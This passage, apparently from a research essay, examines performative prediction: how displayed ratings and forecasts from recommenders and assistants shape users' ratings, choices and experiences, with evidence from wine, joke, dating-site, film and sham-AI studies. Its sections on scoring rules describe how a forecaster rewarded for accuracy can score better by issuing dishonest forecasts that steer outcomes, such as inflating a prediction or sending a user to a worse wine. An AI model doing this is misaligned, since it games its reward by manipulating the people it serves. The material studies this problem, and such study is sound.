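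Learning reduces the part in the first brackets, and steering reduces the part in the second. In the linear wine example, suppose the current assistant predicts 3 and receives ratings of 3. A replacement that predicts 4.5 has a squared error of 2.25 on those ratings. Once the replacement is in use, it receives ratings of 3.45, and its squared error falls to 1.10. Steering has removed just over half of the error, even though the replacement has learned less about the user than the assistant it replaced.

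The distinction also applies when the goal is high ratings. Suppose the shop has another wine that the user would give 3.5 stars blind. An assistant that finds it and describes it accurately raises the rating by 0.5. An assistant that keeps recommending the first wine but displays a prediction of 5 instead of 3 raises the rating by 0.6. Developers who compare average ratings would prefer the second assistant.

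*Performative power* measures how much steering a firm can do. For each action that the firm could take, such as changing its algorithm, find how much the action would change each person's data and average over everyone. The firm's performative power is the largest such average:

P = the maximum, over possible actions, of the average distance between a person's data now and after the action

In the linear example, a platform that now shows an honest 3 could change the rating by at most 0.6 stars, by showing 5 or 1, so its power over this rating is 0.6. A platform's power depends on what counts as data, so the same platform might have a lot of power over ratings and none over enjoyment. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a video platform such as YouTube, where the data could be how long viewers spend on one kind of content, or what sort of videos creators decide to make.

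"Performative Power" proves that the most a firm can gain by taking its own influence into account, compared with ordinary learning from existing data, is proportional to its performative power, so a firm without such power can only learn. Performative power is defined as a maximum over the firm's possible actions, so the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound. Raising the displayed predictions for jokes by 1.5 stars raised users' ratings by 0.57 compared with showing no predictions, so a system that can do this has performative power of at least about 0.57 over its users' ratings.

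In Hardt and colleagues' model, personalized predictions increase a firm's power and outside options reduce it. A monopoly has the most power, while two firms with interchangeable services have none. But the model concerns people who change their own features to get a better prediction, such as video makers who adjust their titles. Competition between assistants may do less to protect someone who consults only one of them before drinking.

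### Can a score reward honest forecasts?

If rewarding accuracy can also reward steering, developers might look for a better scoring rule. A *scoring rule* assigns points to a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome expects the most points from reporting exactly what they believe. Squared error, counted as a penalty, is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models.

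Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. They proved that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast sometimes scores best, even when only one honest forecast exists. If the response to forecasts varies smoothly and at random, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts that treat some outcome as impossible or certain. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper rules can reward manipulation when there are two outcomes.

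One of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples resembles Merton's bank. A newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers react to it. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest, because each matches the chance of a run once it is published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, although the bank probably survives after the first and fails after the second. A forecaster paid for accuracy would do best to announce that a run is certain, even though this would probably ruin the bank. With the paper's response function, that announcement raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and gives the lowest possible expected error, 0.054.

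How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the true probability depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes scored by squared error, the gap is at most the slope of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. The coin forecast reaches this limit. The slope was 0.2 and the forecast was 33 points from 50%, so it missed by 6.7 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 randomly generated responses. The straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

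For two outcomes, they found scoring rules that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honesty, but these rules penalize misstatements very unevenly. If the slope is 0.3 and the forecast must be within one percentage point of the truth, a small misstatement lowers the forecaster's expected score about 12 times as much near 67% as near 50%. Halving the permitted error raises this ratio to about 150. They proved that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect. A model trained this way could therefore be less accurate for some probabilities than for others.

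With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This limit applies to an assistant that forecasts how likely a user is to give each of five star ratings, but not to one that forecasts only whether the user will like the wine.

A different remedy is to stop rewarding forecasters for influencing outcomes. Developers can hold the outcomes fixed while they choose the best forecast for them, then collect new outcomes and repeat. This is ordinary retraining, and if it settles, the forecasts are stable and therefore honest. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained this way may be safer, because it does not choose among honest forecasts to serve a goal of its own. Which honest forecast it reaches depends instead on accidents such as the starting point, as it did for the wine with two accurate predictions.

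### Forecasts that change what people choose

An assistant influences which wine the user drinks as well as how the user rates it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study forecasts conditional on such choices. For example, a forecast of Covid-19 cases can prompt a lockdown that makes the forecast wrong. Separate forecasts for "with a lockdown" and "without one" can both be right whichever the government chooses, provided the forecasts affect cases only through that choice.

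Even then, ordinary scoring rules can reward a lie. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that fits the wine shop. The user has a 50% chance of liking wine A and a 25% chance of liking wine B, and buys whichever the assistant rates higher. An honest assistant sends the user to A, and its expected squared error is 0.25, because a 50% chance is the hardest to predict. If it claims that the chance for A is only 20%, the user buys B, and the expected error falls to 0.19. The assistant improves its score by steering the user to the worse wine. Because the user doesn't try A, no rating can reveal that the forecast for it was false.

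Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, and they propose two solutions. One is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a smaller reward for accuracy. Suppose the assistant in the example earns 1 point if the user likes the wine, plus 0.2 times (1 − squared error). It then earns 0.65 points on average if it is honest and 0.41 if it lies. The accuracy reward must be too small to outweigh the difference between the two wines, so the developers need to know roughly how large that difference is.

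The theorem behind this scheme assumes that the forecast affects which wine the user drinks but not how much they like it. Most of the experiments on wine prices, scores and displayed predictions contradict that assumption, at least for ratings. An assistant rewarded according to the user's ratings would have a reason to overpraise wine A, even when A was the right choice.

The other solution does not need the assumption. Squared error includes the unpredictability of the outcome, which gives a forecaster a reason to make outcomes easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of that unpredictability and score only the remaining gap between the forecast and the true chance. For the coin, the squared gaps are 0.0016 for the forecaster who ignored its influence, 0 for the stable one and 0.0044 for the one with the lowest total error, so the honest forecast now scores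 best. Developers need at least two outcomes under the same forecast to make the estimate, which is easy for a service with many users. The method rewards honest forecasts, but it would still give a perfect score to both 3 and 4 in the threshold example.

### The unknown response

This view assumes that somebody knows, or can find out, how people respond to predictions. The obvious objection is that the whole difficulty lies in specifying that response, which the theory calls the distribution map, and the theory doesn't specify it. Kehrenberg and colleagues surveyed the field in 2026 and knew of no work that had collected a distribution map from real deployments. Researchers either invent one or add an invented reaction to a real dataset. The survey gives three reasons for the gap. Developers would learn the response only to the models they had tried, the results might not carry over to a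 model with a different design, and trying many models on the public could be expensive or unethical.

The objection is fair against any claim to have found the optimal predictor for a real service, but it is weaker against the rest of the theory. Retraining and Perdomo's method for finding calibrated forecasts need only the ratings that arrive, and the negative results do not depend on a particular map.

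The map is also simpler for an assistant's prediction than in the general case. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a special case called *outcome performativity*, in which a prediction about one person affects only that person's outcome and does not change the recorded features. For example, a wine's grape and price stay the same whatever the assistant says about it. Only the curve that relates the displayed prediction to the rating for a given user and wine remains unknown. Developers can estimate such curves if they record the predictions they display and vary some of them at random, and the joke experiment already provides a small part of one such curve.

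Users learn to discount inflated predictions, so their response in the sixth month will probably differ from their response in the first. The basic theory assumes instead that the same predictor always produces the same response, no matter what people have seen before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list extensions in which the data depend on earlier data as well as on the current model, and one in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust and so weaken the effect of later ones. These extensions are closer to how people use an assistant, but they require developers to learn how the response changes over time as well as what it is today.

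## Does the experience change, or only the report?

Developers could use a response curve to forecast how ratings change with the displayed prediction, but they still wouldn't know whether enjoyment changes too. Recommender researchers and sensory scientists can explain the same rise in ratings differently. Settling the dispute requires evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

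### Why timing mattered for beer and wine but not for television

Information can't change an experience that is already over. In the pub experiments, the vinegar put customers off the beer only if they knew about it before drinking, and a critic's score detectably changed wine ratings only when tasters heard it before tasting. Yet television viewers' ratings shifted almost as much when they were given a predicted rating after the episode as when they were given it before.

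Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, explains how such comparisons can separate a change in the experience from a change in the report. Information given after the experience can colour people's memories, or lead them to give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Information given beforehand can do the same and can also change the experience. If both bias the report equally, subtracting the late effect from the early one leaves the effect on the experience itself. For the television episode, this difference is 0.15 stars, with a wide margin of error.

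The two biases may not be equal, though. A viewer who saw the number before the episode may have half forgotten it by the end, while someone who saw it afterwards had it fresh in mind. In that case the subtraction understates the experience effect. The beer experiments could overstate it if customers had made up their minds before they heard about the vinegar.

Response format explains part of the conflict, since only the television viewers answered on the same scale as the number they had seen. In the joke experiments, the gap between raised and lowered predictions was about 30% smaller when the display and the response had different formats. A similar reduction would shrink the late effect for television from 0.55 stars to about 0.39. With about 27 people in each group, Siegrist and Cousin would have missed an effect of that size roughly 70% of the time, so their failure to find a late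 effect is compatible with the television result. They detected an effect of early scores with equally small groups, so that effect was probably larger, unless they were lucky.

The response format can't explain the beer results in the same way. Customers answered the same question whether they learned about the vinegar before or after tasting the beer, but only learning about it beforehand significantly reduced their preference for the beer. (According to the abstract of *Try it, you'll like it*, learning about it afterward also reduced their preference somewhat, so there may be a small effect.) Both sets of results can be explained if a number can bias a rating whenever a person sees it, while knowing what is in a drink affects the experience only if the person knows before tasting.

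Williams objects that early information may change how much attention people pay rather than how their senses work. Customers who expect vinegar may swallow the beer quickly to avoid tasting it. In an earlier experiment by Hoch and Ha, people who received information in advance spent longer examining shirts. This distinction matters more to psychologists than to someone using an assistant. If a prediction makes a user pay more attention to a wine and enjoy it more, it has changed the experience.

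The objection matters more if people stop paying attention. Under the *affective expectation model*, which Williams takes from Wilson and Klaaren, people sometimes save effort by relying on what they expected to feel. A customer who barely tasted the beer might then report what they expected as if they had experienced it.

Williams ran a similar experiment with full-strength and diluted lemonade and found only very weak support for the beer result. The pattern appeared among men but not among women. Almenberg and Dreber, however, found that announcing a high price in advance raised wine ratings only among women. The two studies used different products and information, but their opposite results make it risky to build a theory on either subgroup. Among studies that vary when people receive the information, the beer experiments remain the best evidence that expectations change an experience.

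### What brain scans add

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of which parts of the brain are more active. Researchers can scan people while they drink, before they give a rating. If a stated price affected only the rating, it should not change brain activity during the tasting.

In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of 20 people who believed they were tasting five wines priced from $5 to $90. There were only three wines, and two of them were presented at two different prices, such as $10 in some tastings and $90 in others. A higher stated price raised both the pleasantness ratings and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that many neuroscientists think tracks how pleasant an experience is.

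*Half-Blind Tasting* takes this to mean that tasters are not just pretending to enjoy expensive wine more. Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers who ran the scans, was more cautious in Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*. He described the change in brain activity as the only hard finding. He found it hard to believe that the experience itself was unaffected, but added that "we don't have hard evidence for that".

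*How context alters value* (Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2017) examined the link between price, brain activity and rating more closely. The study analysed scans of 30 people who tasted three wines that each cost €12 a bottle. A screen showed a false price of €3, €6 or €18. Each person took 108 sips of about a quarter of a teaspoon through a tube and rated each sip from 1 to 9. The average rating was 4.19 at €3 and 5.21 at €18.

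Schmidt and colleagues used *mediation analysis* to test whether brain activity accounted for this difference. They estimated how much a higher price increased activity in a region (*a*), and how much ratings rose with that activity among sips at the same price (*b*). The product *a* × *b* is the part of the price effect that the analysis attributes to activity in the region, and the rest is the direct effect.

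Suppose, using invented numbers, that a high price raises ratings by 1 point and activity in the region by 0.5 units. If each extra unit of activity goes with 0.6 extra rating points at a given price, then activity in the region accounts for 0.3 points of the effect (0.5 × 0.6), leaving 0.7 points that it doesn't account for. The full analysis also allows for people in whom the links from price to activity and from activity to rating are both unusually strong or weak.

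The ventral striatum, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior prefrontal cortex passed the test. The first two belong to the brain's valuation system, which responds to things people find rewarding. Price still had a significant direct effect, so activity in these regions accounted for only part of its total effect.

Mediation analysis does not establish that the brain activity caused the higher ratings. The researchers randomized the prices but not the activity, so something else could have influenced both activity and ratings on a particular sip. The task makes this a serious possibility, because participants could see the price and were told to evaluate the wine's pleasantness while they tasted it. Someone who thought "this is the €18 wine, so it must be good" might have shown the same activity without enjoying the wine more.

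The valuation system also responds to expected rewards and money. Seventeen of the participants played a guessing game for 10-cent prizes, and those whose valuation regions responded more to winning also showed a larger effect of price in those regions. The people most sensitive to rewards may have either enjoyed the supposedly expensive wine more or been more excited to receive it.

The statistical evidence also has limits. Schmidt and colleagues found these effects in regions they had chosen in advance, and none remained significant under a stricter correction for searching the whole brain. Their main analysis covered the first three seconds of each tasting. When they analysed all eight seconds, the ventral striatum played a smaller part, and the most prominent mediator was a region associated with controlling attention. They had also excluded 24 of the 54 people they recruited, 17 of them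 for moving their heads too much.

Brain activity can differ without a difference in pleasure. *What Can the Brain Teach Us about Winemaking?* describes scans of people drinking high-alcohol and low-alcohol wines that the researchers had matched for pleasantness. The two kinds produced different activity in the cerebellum and the right insula, although participants rated them almost identically. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex did not differ, as we would expect if that region tracks pleasantness. This result gives some indirect support to Plassmann and colleagues' interpretation.

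The scans therefore make it unlikely that price affects people only when they rate the wine at the end. But the scans can't distinguish greater pleasure from an early judgment that the wine must be good.

### Putting money on it

A person who has to pay for an item has a reason to think carefully about what it is worth to them. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2018) showed people star ratings for digital songs and asked how much they would pay for each song. In the first experiment, the ratings were random. In the second, they were a recommender's predictions that the researchers had altered. In the third, participants had to listen to a sample of each song immediately before pricing it.

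Displayed ratings influenced the offers in all three experiments. The appendix to the willingness-to-pay study also estimates how offers rose with the system's actual prediction of how much a person would like a song. The figures below are in the study's price units.

| Experiment | Effect of one more displayed star | Effect of one more star in the real prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 3.6 | 6.3 |
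| Altered predictions | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Listening to a sample before pricing | 2.0 | 8.5 |

An extra star on the display had more than half the effect of an extra star of predicted liking in the first experiment, and about a quarter of the effect in the other two. The third analysis also allowed the display's influence to change during the session, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others and does not establish that listening weakened the effect.

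People asked for a price can't just copy a star rating, and having to pay real money can make careless answers costly. Adomavicius and colleagues cite Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's 1964 method, in which a person states the most they would pay for an item and a price is then drawn at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the person buys the item at the drawn price. Someone who overstates what a song is worth to them may therefore pay too much, and someone who understates it may miss a bargain.

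But even a sincere offer reflects what a person believes as well as what they have felt. Someone who has heard a song once has to guess how much they will enjoy it the tenth time. If they trust the recommender, a high rating may persuade them that the song will grow on them, so they offer more even though the sample sounded no better. Using real money can reduce careless reporting, but a higher offer could still reflect a more optimistic forecast rather than a better experience.

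In half of the tastings in the wine scans, participants paid 10% of the stated bottle price from money they had earned earlier. Paying made no difference to the effect of price on their ratings. However, the amount did not depend on their rating, so the payment gave them no reason to rate the wine more accurately.

In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) found that star ratings, download counts and recommendations had no effect on which songs people bought when they spent real money and had plenty of time to explore the songs first. When the researchers made exploration slightly more cumbersome, purchases became more unequal, which they attribute to people taking shortcuts.

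This counts against a large, lasting change in how good a recommended song sounds, since such a change should also affect what people buy. It doesn't rule out a change that fades as the listener gets to know the song. The two studies also measured different things, and a displayed rating may raise the price someone names for a song without changing which song they prefer.

### Do low expectations hurt more than high ones help?

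Most of these experiments compare a high cue with a low one. An assistant's developers also need to know how each compares with no cue, because a gap between high and low could come entirely from the harm that low expectations do.

*Half-Blind Tasting* made this comparison with 53 people at Berkeley. Each person tasted two glasses of the same wine, one poured from a bottle with its label and price on view and the other from a bottle in a paper bag. Thirty-five people tasted a $5 wine and 18 tasted a $50 wine. If the label and price had no influence, about half of the tasters should have preferred the visible bottle.

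The table shows changes relative to having no cue. The figures for the Basel tasting compare wine tasted with each false price to the same wine tasted without a price.

| Experiment | Measure | Low cue | High cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine in the scanner (€3 or €18) | Rating from 1 to 9 | −0.83 | +0.18 |
| Basel tasting (16 or 40 francs) | Rating from 1 to 6 | 0.00 | +0.51 |
| Berkeley tasting ($5 or $50) | Share preferring the visible bottle | −24 points | +9 points |
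| Berkeley tasting ($5 or $50) | Stated willingness to pay | −$2.19 | +$4.78 |
| Television episode (1.5 or 4.5 stars) | Stars | −0.44 | +0.26 |
| Jokes (lowered or raised by 1.5 stars) | Stars | −0.49 | +0.57 |

At Berkeley, the same people seem to show opposite patterns. The low price had more influence on which glass they preferred, while the high price had more influence on what they said they would pay. People can raise an offer by more than they can lower it, so the two measures need not agree. The increase in the share preferring the $50 bottle was also not statistically significant.

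The scanner study is weak evidence that a low price spoils a wine while a high price barely improves it. Compared with the blind score, the loss at €3 was 0.65 points larger than the gain at €18, but the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.55 for this difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Schmidt and colleagues' significance test compares the change at €3 with the change at €18, and the blind score cancels out of that comparison. The test can therefore show that price mattered, but not that the loss exceeded the gain.

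The blind score of 5.03 is also a doubtful baseline. Participants gave it a week later, outside the scanner, after larger sips and in answer to a differently worded question. Their ratings had fallen during the scanning session, and the published model implies that the earliest sips scored about 0.3 points above the session's average. Participants tasted only one sample of each wine in the blind tasting, so their ratings probably fell less. If the blind score was 0.33 points too high for a fair comparison, the loss and the gain were equal.

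The Basel experiment has a different weakness. Werner and colleagues raised the price of only the cheap wine and lowered the price of only the expensive one, so a difference between the wines could be mistaken for a difference between the effects of high and low prices.

The prices may explain some of the disagreement. Most people would consider €3, the low price in the scanner study, very cheap for a bottle of wine. The false low price in Basel, 16 francs, may have struck visitors as ordinary. It was worth about $16, close to what the Berkeley tasters said they usually spent. The false high price in Basel was four times the wine's real price, while the high price in the scanner study was only one and a half times the real one. Each study found the larger effect for the price that was probably further from what drinkers were used to.

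The benefit of an assistant predicting 4.5 stars therefore depends on what the user would have expected without a prediction. Someone who already expects a good wine has less to gain than someone who expects a poor one. If every recommendation comes with 4.5 stars, users may start to treat that as normal, and an honest prediction of 4 could then lower their expectations.

Comparing high predictions with low ones would exaggerate how much praise adds. In the scanner study, the difference was 1.02 points between €18 and €3, but only 0.18 between €18 and no price. If an assistant's predictions worked the same way, making no prediction would be almost as good as making a high one. The joke experiment gives more reason to think that high predictions raise ratings, but it can't show how much of the rise reflected greater enjoyment.

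### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive test would vary when people see a prediction, then discredit it before they rate the experience. Researchers could serve everyone the same wine and randomly assign each person a prediction of 2 or 4.5 stars, shown either before or after tasting. Before collecting any ratings, they would reveal that a computer had picked the number at random. Participants would then rate the wine on a scale without stars and choose whether to immediately drink another glass of it or a glass of a standard wine.

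People who had treated the prediction as information about quality would now have a reason to disregard it. The number might still influence some of them, but it should also influence some of those who saw it late. If the gap in ratings between high and low predictions were still larger among people who saw the number early, the prediction probably changed how they experienced the tasting. Equal gaps would suggest that it changed only what they reported. An additional group with no prediction would show whether high numbers had raised ratings or low ones had lowered them.

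In Williams's pilot study, participants who knew they would have to state a preference often blurted it out before receiving the late information, so Williams did not reveal the question in the main experiment until participants had finished tasting. Waiting to reveal the question would make it less likely that people in the late groups had already committed themselves to an answer.

The test would need many more people than the earlier ones. Suppose ratings vary as much as they did for the television episode, with a standard deviation of about one star. To have an 80% chance of detecting an experience effect of 0.3 stars, researchers would need about 350 people in each of the four groups that see a prediction. The television experiment had about 30 per group. Detecting an effect of 0.15 stars, which is what the television experiment estimated, would take about 1,400 per group.

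## How much of an accurate prediction is knowledge and how much is influence?

Suppose an assistant predicts 4.5 stars for one wine and 3 for another, and the user's ratings match both predictions. The assistant may have correctly identified which wine the user would prefer anyway, or its predictions may have created the difference. Researchers can investigate this without first settling whether predictions change enjoyment or only ratings. They need to vary the displayed rating independently of the system's actual prediction, for example by displaying 4.5 stars for a wine that the system scores at 3.

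### Bad matches presented as good ones

The dating site OkCupid ran this kind of test on its users. It gives each pair a match percentage based on their answers to a series of questions. Rudder (2014), in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, wrote that the percentage predicted how well conversations went, but that the company had always suspected it might work only because the site told people it did. So OkCupid told some pairs with a true match of 30% that they were a 90% match, and told some 90% pairs that they were a bad match. The sociology site The Society Pages adds that the full test also included 60% pairs, and that the displayed figure was random and wrong two-thirds of the time.

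OkCupid counted an exchange of four messages as a real conversation. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* gives the chance that a first message led to one:

| True match | Displayed as 30% | Displayed as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

If OkCupid had displayed only true percentages, its records would have shown a 10% chance of a conversation for bad matches and a 20% chance for good ones, so being a good match would have seemed to double the chance. But when both kinds of pair saw 30%, good matches were ahead by only 6 points, and when both saw 90%, they were ahead by 3. Knowledge therefore accounts for 3 to 6 of the 10 points, and influence for the other 4 to 7. The split is a range because displaying 90% instead of 30% added 4 points for good matches and 7 for bad ones.

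Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth", which fits the 17% and 16% in the table. CNNMoney gives no sample sizes, so the differences could be less reliable than they look. The table also leaves out the display's effect on how many conversations could begin. Users sent more first messages when the site told them they were compatible.

Several readers objected that exchanging messages is not the same as liking someone. One, commenting on Rudder's post, called the match percentage a kind of advertisement that persuades people to give each other a chance. This reader had spent two hours talking to boring dates because the site put the match above 90%. A reader of The Society Pages pointed out that four messages are not even one date. Rudder reported a similar, though noisier, pattern when users exchanged contact details, but they also do this before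 they meet.

Another finding in Rudder's post supports the objection. People who used OkCupid's blind-date app had a good time more or less regardless of how attractive their date was, even though they judged people by their looks when browsing the site. Their online behaviour was a poor guide to whose company they would enjoy. The match experiment is therefore decent evidence that a displayed score influences whom people pursue, but weak evidence that it makes them like each other.

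### What people watch and what they expect

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) ran a more carefully controlled experiment on MovieLens, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*. For each of about 1,000 members, they ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They then randomly assigned one film from each consecutive three to each of three sets, so the sets of 250 had almost identical predicted ratings. For the next six months, the site recommended films from only one set. The researchers surveyed members about what they expected of films in that set and in a second, "exposure-only" set. The surveys showed each film's title and poster but not its predicted rating. Films in the third set, the control, were neither recommended nor included in the surveys.

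In the authors' preferred analysis, members watched 1.2% of the control films. Exposure raised this by 0.2 percentage points and recommendation added another 1.8, for a total of 3.2%. (The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as the gain over the control films, but its regression table shows them as an addition to the effect of exposure.) Counting every viewing as a success would credit the recommender with the full 3.2%, although more than a third of those viewings would have happened anyway.

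The split between exposure and recommendation depends on how the researchers count viewings. The figures above include only viewings with evidence that the member watched the film during the experiment. When Aridor and colleagues counted any new rating as a viewing, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation 1.3. The surveys may have reminded some members to rate films they had seen long before.

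Recommendations had much less effect on what members expected. On average, recommending a film did not bring a member's expected rating closer to the site's prediction. The effect varied with how sure members were, and the estimates imply that expected ratings moved about 0.05 stars closer to the prediction for the least certain members and about 0.05 stars further away for the most certain. Even with an assimilation ratio of 0.35, a 0.05-star shift in expectation would change the eventual rating by less than 0.02 stars.

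This may understate the influence on expectations, because members who were persuaded by a recommendation to watch the film soon afterward could not be asked again what they expected. Recommending a film also made members more likely to open its details page, by 4.5 percentage points over a baseline of 1.2%, so some of the effect may have come from the trailer or the cast list.

The experiment measures influence well, but it doesn't measure how much the recommender contributed by selecting the 750 films. Members would probably have watched fewer than 1.2% of a random selection from the whole catalogue. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, separately estimates the effect of showing a title to someone and the effect of targeting, which means choosing the right people to show it to. Exposure increased viewing meaningfully, but targeting mattered more. The advantage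 of targeting was greater for mid-sized titles than for niche ones or those with very broad appeal. The study measures viewing, not whether people enjoyed what they watched.

### Forecasts that nobody saw

A forecast that the user never sees cannot influence the user, so its accuracy must come from knowledge. In their study of MovieLens, Chen and colleagues trained recommenders on up to 33 million ratings and worked out afterwards what each recommender would have predicted for the 551 ratings in their main sample. One used matrix factorization, which describes each member and film by a list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists fit together. Another was an item-neighbourhood model, which relied on the member's ratings of similar films. A third combined all the machine forecasts with other facts about the film and the member.

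The members' own guesses came from a prompt on the MovieLens homepage, described in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024). The prompt showed eight films at a time and asked members who had not seen a film how they would rate it and how sure they were. Members ignored 98.8% of these requests, so the guesses come from unusually willing participants.

The table shows how closely each forecast correlated with members' ratings. The last column covers the 238 ratings that members had entered at least a month before reporting the film as unseen.

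| Forecast | Films rated after the guess | Films rated before the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MovieLens prediction | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Combined model | 0.59 | not reported |

For the films in the first column, the three trained recommenders did much better than the site's own predictions, although only the site's predictions had any chance to influence members. Whatever that influence added, it did not make up for the difference in knowledge. (The trained recommenders could have benefited indirectly, since they learned from ratings that earlier displayed predictions may have shifted.)

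The members' guesses could not have influenced the older ratings in the last column, and their correlation with ratings at least a year old rose to 0.79. Most of the guesses' accuracy therefore seems to come from knowledge.

Matrix factorization and the neighbourhood model did about 0.16 better on the previously rated films, which suggests that these were easier to predict, but the members' guesses did not improve. One possible reason is that stating a guess had pulled members' later ratings towards it in the main sample. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that the models had unusually good data, because the members who had rated these older, more popular films had a median of 1,941 past ratings.

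The timing of the ratings favours Chen and colleagues' explanation. If members were repeating a number they remembered, the guess should lose its advantage over matrix factorization, whose predictions nobody saw, as the memory fades. But the advantage was larger for ratings entered at least six months after the guess. The guess's correlation with those ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.69 in the full sample, while matrix factorization's was 0.37, compared with 0.54.

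Members don't seem to have copied the site's predictions either. Their guesses matched the prediction, rounded to the nearest half star, 14.9% of the time, and would have matched 13.1% of the time if each member's guesses had been paired at random with the predictions for other films. Adding the guess to all the information the models had reduced the forecast's squared error by 26%, so users often know things about their own tastes that a recommender has not learned.

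### When people believe an AI is helping them

Experiments with a sham AI, a kind of placebo, test influence without knowledge. Researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI, so any benefit must come from what people believe.

Kosch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave 75 people two sets of 40 word puzzles. For one set, they said an AI was reading each person's stress level through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit. Nothing was actually adjusting the puzzles.

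| Puzzles out of 40 | With the supposed AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to solve | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| Solved | 24.5 | 24.3 |

People expected an AI to help them solve about three more puzzles. The AI did not exist, and they solved practically the same number when they believed they had its help as when they worked without it. Afterwards they still believed that they had done better with it. The forecast in the first column was almost perfect because people had underestimated how well they would do by themselves. Someone who looked only at that column might credit the AI.

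Expectations may have had a real effect on performance. People who expected more help from the AI tended to do relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28). Those with high expectations may have tried harder, or some people may have correctly sensed that they would do better in one round than the other.

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) did find a change in performance. 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen, with and without a sham AI that supposedly adjusted the pace. With the AI, they responded in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%. These gains are tiny, and practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session. The gains also appeared among people who had been told that the AI would make them worse.

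Belief may not have caused the improvement. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they fully believed in the AI, and the effect was no larger among them than among the sceptics.

Kloft and colleagues also asked whether the AI had made the task more enjoyable, on a scale where 4 was neutral. The average answer was only neutral (4.0) among people who had heard a positive description of the AI, and 3.3 among those who had heard a negative one. The difference fell just short of the study's threshold for a detectable effect.

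In the most recent follow-up, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They told the students that machine learning was smoothing the cursor's movements in one round and that a wrist sensor was guiding it in another. The students expected to do better in both rounds than with the mouse alone, but their speed and accuracy did not change, and neither did their ratings of the mouse's usability or of how demanding the task was. With so few participants, the study could have missed an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found.

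Belief seems to matter more when the outcome is an experience. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which merely mentioning AI made players find a game more immersive, and contrast it with productivity studies that found no change on standard questionnaires. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) used a real chatbot and changed only what people heard about its motives. People who believed it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. A description doesn't give people the skill to solve a puzzle, but the only way to check how immersive a game feels is to ask the player.

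### Labels that lower enjoyment

Labeling something as AI-made can also have the opposite effect. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people like the same painting less when told that an AI made it, and that AI labels make music less appealing too. Because the work is identical under each label, the whole difference comes from influence.

Two recent experiments included a group that saw no label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 people one of two AI-written short stories and attributed it to a human, an AI or nobody. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) compared music labelled as a soundtrack, music labelled as AI-generated and unlabelled music.

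| Measure | Human or soundtrack label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of a story, from 1 to 7 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Liking for music | 3.15 | 2.89 | 2.87 |

The AI label did not noticeably reduce enjoyment below the level with no label in either experiment. The soundtrack label raised liking for the music, which would have looked like a penalty for AI without an unlabelled group. The differences in the story experiment were not statistically significant, but they can't rule out a moderate penalty, because the published averages are compatible with the AI label lowering enjoyment by up to about 0.65 points compared with the human label.

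The story labels did change how much effort people thought the writing took. Readers estimated that the story took 148 minutes to write when a human was named as the author and 6 minutes when an AI was. Those who thought it took longer also enjoyed it more. This doesn't show that perceived effort increased their enjoyment, because people may assume that a story they liked took a long time to write.

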